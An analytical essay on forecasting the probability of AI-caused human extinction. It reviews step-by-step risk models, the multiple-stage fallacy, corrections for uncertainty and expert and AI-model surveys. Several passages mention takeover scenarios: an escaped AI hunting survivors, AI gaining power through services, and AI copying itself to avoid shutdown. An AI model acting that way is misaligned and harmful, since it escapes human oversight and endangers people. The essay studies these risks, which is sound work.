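The last factor depends on when superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence built in 2029 would have seven years to cause extinction before the deadline, and one built in early 2036 would have a few months. A forecaster with Patel's timelines should therefore use a higher value for the last factor as well as the first, which widens the gap between the estimates from early and late timelines.

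### How everyone could die

The third factor, the chance that everyone dies after a loss of control, is the hardest to connect to evidence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans.

The classification has five categories: unintentional deaths, and deaths intended by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, so that the categories don't overlap and forecasters can add up their probabilities.

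The unintentional example begins with companies using language models for their correspondence. Robots later acquire legal rights and become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable. People starve and have too little money or political power to stop it. In the example about states, armies of drones follow fixed rules for retaliation, and a border violation escalates into a world war. In the example about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government vaccinates its staff and releases a pathogen, then tries and fails to use the vaccine to bargain.

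Several of these disasters don't require anyone to lose control of a superintelligence. The company's robots, for example, do what the company wants. The four-step chain therefore leaves out some of the ways AI could kill everyone. To cover them, a forecaster has to estimate their probability separately and add it to the product.

The word "almost" matters in these examples because the vaccinated employees might survive, and then humanity would not be extinct. If 7,000 people were enough to re-establish the species, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the present population to cause extinction. The deadliest strains of Ebola kill about 90% of the people they infect. This gap is a good reason to give the third factor a low value for an ordinary pandemic or war.

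That reason is weaker if an AI is deliberately hunting survivors. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with an intelligent system that works against the people trying to contain it. But he also points out that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable services, and that its developers might remove any tendency to harm people directly but not its other unwanted goals. A value of 0.4 for the third factor implies that a system that has escaped control would fairly often have both a reason to kill everyone and the means to do it. A forecaster who uses 0.1 thinks it would usually lack one or the other.

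The probability of catastrophe within a decade also depends on how fast each scenario unfolds. The pathogen kills most people within months, but starvation through the gradual loss of farmland takes years after robots have come to dominate the economy. Even if that process began now, it might not be complete by 2036.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known criticism of this method. Its example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. The product is 1.6%, and Silver published 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

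Silver seems to have based his later figures on Trump as he appeared in 2015, when he should have based them on a Trump who had already surprised everyone four times. A simple model shows how large this error can be. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true would give each failure 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. The first failure is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so it raises the chance of the second to 82%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 89%.

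Carlsmith's probabilities were explicitly conditional, so in principle they avoid this error. Yudkowsky replies that people who only imagine a surprise change their minds much less than people who live through it. But one failure can also make the next less likely, because an early, limited AI disaster might frighten governments into strict controls.

Another error is to overlook alternative routes. If a catastrophe can happen without one of the listed steps, the product is only a lower bound. Carlsmith acknowledged this and said he would add a percentage point or two for cases that didn't fit his premises. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so he either saw substantial risk from other routes or didn't trust the multiplication.

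A more recent dispute involves an estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog of the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill or disempower everyone. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that other methods work if training doesn't, 60% that people see a near miss and shut the systems down if those methods fail too, and 20% that the AI can't defeat humanity even then. The chance that none of these saves humanity is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

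Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, and that people could gradually lose power without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had also separately put the risk from misuse at 8%. If that doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, the forecaster's total is above 10%, and quoting only the 2.6% would leave out most of it.

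Yudkowsky also observed that people tend to choose middling probabilities. Anyone reluctant to go above 80% for any step will get a low result from a long list. Ten steps at 80%, for example, multiply to 11%. A sceptic can exploit this by adding steps. The same habit can also inflate the estimated risk. Harms imagines someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The 1% annual risk seems modest but implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

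The direction of the bias depends on whether the steps are things that must go wrong or things that must go right. Five steps at 50% each give a 3% probability of catastrophe if all five must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and 97% if all five must go right for humanity to survive. Soares told Carlsmith that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also reason from the ways humanity could survive, which they call survival stories. They challenge one such story, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in aligning it, partly by arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

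The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky's other example had been Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) would work. Kaufman wrote that he had made his probabilities conditional and had hoped for a high answer. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total. He accepted that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises vividly enough, but argued that two examples couldn't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

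But businesses can compare their estimates with thousands of visits, and the tournament's questions had answers within a year or so. Forecasters of AI catastrophe lack such feedback, but they can estimate the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of the steps. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises gave an overall estimate of 1%, but their combined answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. Part of the gap may come from combining many people's answers premise by premise. The rest suggests either that they didn't fully condition each answer on the earlier premises or that their overall estimate allowed for something the premises left out.

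Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gave 4.6%. That is close to his original answer, but he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Uncertainty about the factors

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates argued that forecasters overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore their uncertainty about each one. Bates asked 42 readers of blogs and forums about AI risk for the probabilities of steps much like Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence, and they set no deadline. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying one randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

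The results are mostly low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not change the total. In the earlier example with three failures, suppose each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and the three are now independent. There are eight equally likely combinations: one gives 73%, three give 8.1%, three give 0.9% and one gives 0.1%, so half are below 1%.

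But their average is 12.5%, the same figure a forecaster gets by using 50% for each step, because the mean of the product of independent factors equals the product of their means. Uncertainty about the factors makes low-risk worlds more common but the remaining ones more dangerous, and leaves the overall probability unchanged.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, whereas the ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.6%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. Bates and some commenters defended it as a good way to combine the opinions of different experts.

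One commenter shows why the choice of mean matters with the example of a gambler who wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, which the gambler considers equally likely. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%. Over many such games the gambler would win 25% of the time, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of odds is 9%, and someone who used it would turn down good bets. As with Freitas-Groff's classes, the ordinary mean is the right summary if the simulations represent worlds that people might be living in.

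Picking each step's answer from a different person causes a second problem. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each, their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. A simulation that mixes their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because it treats a general disagreement about how dangerous AI is as six unrelated disagreements. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary mean was 17.3%. Mixing the answers lowered it to 9.6%, and then switching to the geometric mean of odds lowered the estimate to 1.6%. Bates conceded that correlation between the steps was the strongest objection, but found only modest correlations in the survey and thought the low-risk result would hold.

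The result shows that a 10% estimate can be an average over many fairly safe worlds and a few very dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that the probability is 1.6%. Bates concluded that finding out which kind of world we live in would be worth more than refining the average.

### Allowing for a faulty model

A forecaster may also be wrong about the whole structure of the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

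P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

They imagined a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

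For the lower ten-year example, suppose the four-step model has a 90% chance of being sound and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The corrected figure is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.59%, almost six times the original 0.1%. With the same assumptions, the higher example falls from 6.4% to 6.3%. The higher forecast is then about 11 times the lower one, compared with 64 times before the correction.

A 10% chance of a faulty model is a modest allowance. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, a model that applies the theory adequately to the case, and correct calculations. A forecaster who is 97% sure of each is only 91% sure of all three, and few people would claim to be 97% sure that "loss of control, then death" correctly describes how superintelligence could end humanity. Even the calculations are less reliable than they look. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found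 errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits that found errors in 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

The weak point of the correction is the 5% fallback. It contributes 0.5 of the 0.59 percentage points, and the formula doesn't determine it. With a fallback of 0.1%, the corrected figure would still be 0.1%. A forecaster could take the fallback from base rates or other people's estimates, but would have to defend that choice.

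Very low figures are the most vulnerable to errors in the argument behind them. Grilo's estimate of 1 in 10 million would rise to about 1 in 100,000 if its argument had a 1% chance of being wrong and the risk in that case were 0.1%.

A second, independent argument reduces the effect of a flaw in the first. If two arguments both give 0.1%, and each independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. If the estimate is 5% when every argument is flawed, the overall estimate falls from 0.59% with one argument to about 0.15% with two. But forecasters who have read the same reports and use the same list of steps don't have independent arguments.

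### Fault trees and AI risk models

Engineers have long used a more detailed version of this method for nuclear reactors. They start from an accident, such as a core meltdown, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, which they draw as a diagram called a fault tree. They multiply probabilities where several things must all fail, and add them, with a correction for overlap, where any one failure is enough. A fault tree can therefore include the alternative routes to an accident that a simple chain leaves out.

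The first large study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that would mean about 0.7 meltdowns, but five reactor cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The actual rate was therefore about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, seven times the estimate, or four times if Fukushima counts as a single event. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

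Fukushima also shows the danger of treating failures as independent. Each reactor had backup generators, and the chance that several would break down separately on the same day was tiny, but a single tsunami flooded nearly all of them.

An error of four to seven times is small by the standards of AI forecasts, and the engineers knew how a reactor worked and had records of how often pumps and valves failed, advantages that AI forecasters lack. The closest equivalents for AI cover narrower dangers. In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine quantitative models of cyberattacks that use AI. The models divide each attack into steps and use expert judgement to convert an AI system's benchmark scores into its effect on the chance of success.

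*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses extinction the way engineers analyse how a system could fail. It examines conditions such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, and treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Its model is conceptual. Turning it into a number would require a probability for each condition, and those probabilities would have to come from expert judgement because no one has failure records for a superintelligence.

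## Figures from surveys, forecasting panels and AI models

Many of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from polls. Researchers put the same question to a group of people, or more recently to several AI models, and publish the median answer. Each answer is a credence, like Hubinger's, and respondents may have reached it through base rates, a chain of steps or intuition. The result depends heavily on who takes part.

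### AI researchers in 2023

The most quoted poll is an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. Each saw one of three questions, assigned at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

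In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 655 researchers asked about the next 100 years gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The 1,321 asked with no time limit gave the same median and a mean of 16.2%. Answers to the third question, about humans being unable to control advanced AI, had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

The means are higher because a minority gave very high answers. On the 100-year question, at least a quarter of respondents said about 20% or more. If the risk were constant over time, 5% in a century would be about 0.5% per decade, but respondents did not say when in the century the danger would come.

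The figures are also three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results should be out soon.

### A tournament that changed few minds

A year before that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get specialists and superforecasters to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and accurate predictions of what other participants would say, because it could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the fact. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes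 that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and specialists in existential risk generally gave 4.75%. The AI specialists were a small group, and Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for their median. The superforecasters' interval was 0.10% to 0.75%. These intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's opinion and don't include each forecaster's own uncertainty.

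The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms that neither side moved the other much in four months. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime, and another thought the subject was too complex for comment threads. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions.

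The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, but the institute contacted some of the forecasters again in May 2023, and most of them kept their estimates. Scepticism about future progress doesn't explain much of the gap either, because superforecasters' median rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

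The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing theories work together to design a test of them (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg and Karger later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

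At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. The groups also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair.

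Probability theory limits how much people can expect to change their minds. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. In an invented example that satisfies this rule, a worried forecaster at 20% thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find dangerous abilities. The forecaster would move to 24% if they did and to 14% if they found nothing. A sceptic at 0.12% gives the discovery a 10% chance and would move to 0.75% with it or 0.05% without it. The discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate about sixfold but still widen the gap between the two, from 19.9 to 23.3 percentage points. Finding nothing would narrow the gap to about 14 points. Measured in percentage points, most of any convergence has to come from the worried side.

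The two groups' best cruxes, the questions expected to change their forecasts most, were also mostly different. The worried group's were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies or AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects would do little to change either group's forecast.

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For the next thousand years, their estimates of a severely bad outcome, including large falls in population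 or wellbeing, were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which is critical to a ten-year estimate.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a three-year survey of a standing group of experts, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). The panel started with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists for the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity.

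The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Experts also gave estimates for two scenarios set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the medians are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

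The panel thought smaller disasters quite likely. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%.

Much higher figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts included professors, government policymakers, corporate risk managers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic,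 over the next five years.

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% if nobody took additional precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, it was 21.5%, or 12% with cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina would easily pass the financial threshold by Carlsmith's figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

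The answer format may also have raised these figures. Someone with no opinion who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20% on catastrophe. Even with precautions, none of the 24 averages fell below 5%, although the list included risks such as unequal performance across groups of users. The risks also can't be added up because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, they overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

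In February 2026, 59 people attending a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment.

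### AI models as forecasters

On September 11, 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks AI models for similar probabilities every week. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses four of the most capable models and publishes the median of their answers. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short justification, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

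The four models' median probability for a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two must average 6% to give that median, so both were between 4.5% and 7.5%. The models' estimates for 2030 were about 1.4 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities would improve faster than they predicted over the next six months.

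The institute trusts these forecasts because the best models now match superforecasters on its benchmark of short-term questions. But if a forecast about 2050 is wrong, nobody can learn from the error for decades.

| Exercise | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
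| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | extinction by AI | 2100 | median 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | superforecasters | extinction by AI | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 worried participants | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | median 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | median 0.12% |
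| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | medians 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP, slow progress | AI experts | same | same | medians 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | AI experts | same | same | medians 1% / 5% / 10% |
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | experts on dangerous capabilities | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | mean 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people at a meeting | extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | median 25% |
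| AIRO, 2026 | 4 AI models | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | medians 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

None of these exercises included a question about the chance of extinction within ten years. LEAP comes closest, with median forecasts for a global catastrophe of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, so its median for 2036 should lie between those figures.

### Who chooses to answer

Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording and answer format differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. People who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.

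The same bias could affect the AI Impacts survey, since 85% of the people invited didn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Open Philanthropy helped fund the survey and also funded the adversarial collaboration.

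AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers dominated the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", much of the funding went to paying respondents, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

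This is good evidence that activists did not dominate the survey, but a milder bias is harder to rule out. On a question that every participant received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, if machines surpass humans at every task. If researchers with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their share of all the researchers invited would be about half. On the same question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance. Even if that group had been three times as likely to respond, about 17% of all the researchers invited would hold that view.

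Selection is stronger in the smaller groups. In the persuasion tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed strongly, so its figures of 20% and 0.12% represent two ends of a debate and shouldn't be taken as what experts and superforecasters generally believe. Few people who put the risk at 0.1% would make a career of reducing it, and the lowest answer at the meeting of AI safety leaders was 5%.

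### The influence of published figures

Respondents who have seen other people's estimates may stay close to them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, then learn that the median is 2% and each move halfway towards it. Their new estimates are about 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 6% and 16%. The median is still 2%, but the highest estimate has gone from 300 times the lowest to about 15 times, even though the forecasters have learned nothing new about AI.

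A Delphi study can lead respondents to imitate one another because it shows them a histogram of the previous round's answers. It also shows them each other's reasons, which can correct misunderstandings, and the final averages don't show whether the histogram or the reasons changed people's minds. The AI Impacts invitation linked to earlier surveys, so its respondents could have copied earlier answers too. But the 5% figure from respondents with little interest in the subject suggests that habit may matter more than imitation. People often say 5% when they mean "unlikely", and members of the public gave far lower answers when a question included examples of very small odds.

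AIRO's models can find published estimates when they search the web, including misreported ones. For example, the institute says in its launch announcement that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he didn't specify extinction or a deadline. The models evidently don't just copy the LEAP experts, since the models' median for 2050 is three times the experts' median.

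People can also influence each other's estimates without publishing a number. In the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

### What averaging can repair

Combining many answers removes errors that point in different directions. If n forecasters' errors each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

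σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasters' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average shrinks towards zero as the group grows. But when ρ is 0.25, that variance never falls below a quarter of σ², so a thousand forecasters are no better than four independent ones. Forecasters who read the same reports or share a professional culture may well have errors at least this correlated. AIRO's first four models all came from OpenAI or Anthropic and were probably trained on much of the same text.

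A large sample can therefore measure opinion precisely and still be far from the truth. The AI researchers' 100-year answers had a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points. With 655 respondents, the standard error of the mean is 22.2/√655, or about 0.9 points. Repeating the survey with similar researchers would probably give a mean within two or three points of 14.4%, but the new mean would also reflect any mistake that most AI researchers make.

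The choice between mean and median also matters. A few careless or extreme answers barely affect a median, but a median of 5% would stay the same if everyone who had said 20% changed their answer to 90%. Readers therefore can't tell from LEAP's headline medians whether the more pessimistic experts answered 10% or 80%.

### Specialists or generalist forecasters

Specialists know more about the technology. McCluskey found that many superforecasters in the tournament suspected AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Alexander thinks a few months of discussion, which also covered dozens of other questions, was too little for people new to the arguments.

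But an AI specialist isn't necessarily a specialist in AI catastrophe. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the experts, but noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

The adversarial collaboration also makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' low figures. After a median of 80 hours' work, the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well but had barely changed their estimates. A commenter on the study objected that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

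Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, but only on questions that resolved within about two years. They also have less at stake. Another commenter argued that a long argument is probably not strong enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. The same commenter added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe their work is among the most important in history. A third had pointed out that the worried side needs longer arguments because it predicts something without precedent, while sceptics can just say that it has never happened. The lack of precedent explains why the arguments are long, but doesn't make them more reliable.

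Two results from the tournament suggest that knowledge of AI accounts for only part of the gap. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks put the probability of extinction from AI five times as high as the superforecasters did. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the difference may therefore come from a general tendency to expect disasters. In LEAP, however, the superforecasters thought the smaller disaster more likely than the experts did, so they aren't simply complacent about AI.

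Alexander, who had put extinction by AI at 33%, lowered his estimate to 20–25% after reading the tournament's results. He noted that the specialists and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the aim was to show what both groups believed, and that both might be wrong.

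Someone who needs a single number can weight each group's estimate by the chance that it is right. With the adversarial collaboration's figures for 2100, a 25% weight on the worried group gives 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.12%, or 5.1%. A 5% weight gives 1.1%. Replacing the sceptics' 0.12% with zero would change either result by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the worried group. It stays below 0.5% only if that weight is less than about 2%.

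## Checking whether the figures are consistent

Anyone can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other, even though forecasts for 2036 can't be scored yet. Every set of credences must obey a few rules of probability theory, so a forecaster who breaks one has made a mistake, whatever happens with AI.

### Rules for a single forecaster

A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that contains it. Someone who gives extinction 10% within ten years and a global catastrophe 5% has made an error. A short period can't carry more risk than a longer one that includes it. And the figures for separate scenarios, weighted by the probability of each scenario, must average to the overall figure. If progress in AI can only be rapid or slow, then

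P(E) = P(rapid) × P(E | rapid) + P(slow) × P(E | slow).

Some forecasters break these rules. A participant in the 2022 persuasion tournament recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Asked how many people would ever live in the future, one forecaster gave a number below 100.

Other figures are consistent. According to 80,000 Hours, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave about a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This case contributes 1% × 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, to their overall 0.1%, so their estimate without such a finding must be about 0.09%. To stay consistent with these figures, the sceptics would have to raise their estimate tenfold if testers did report this.

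Breaking a rule shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The forecaster with 10% for extinction and 5% for catastrophe could lower the first or raise the second. Passing the tests doesn't show that the figures are accurate. Someone who gives every disaster a probability of zero is consistent, and so is someone who is certain that everyone will die next year.

### The averaging rule applied to LEAP

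The ninth wave of LEAP, the standing expert panel, provides enough figures to try the averaging rule. The Forecasting Research Institute published median forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI for a world of slow progress to 2030 and for one of rapid progress, and it also has medians with no scenario attached. Leaving aside the middle scenario, of moderate progress, these fix the weight on rapid progress:

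weight = (overall − slow) / (rapid − slow).

| Deadline | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress | Implied weight on rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 37.5% |

All three weights estimate the chance of rapid progress by 2030, so they should be equal. The middle scenario can explain why they aren't. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world was closest to the rapid scenario, and 28% to say it was closest to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the middle. With those weights, the scenario figures match the overall medians if the middle scenario's risk is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each of these lies between the slow and rapid figures, so the panel's estimates pass this consistency check.

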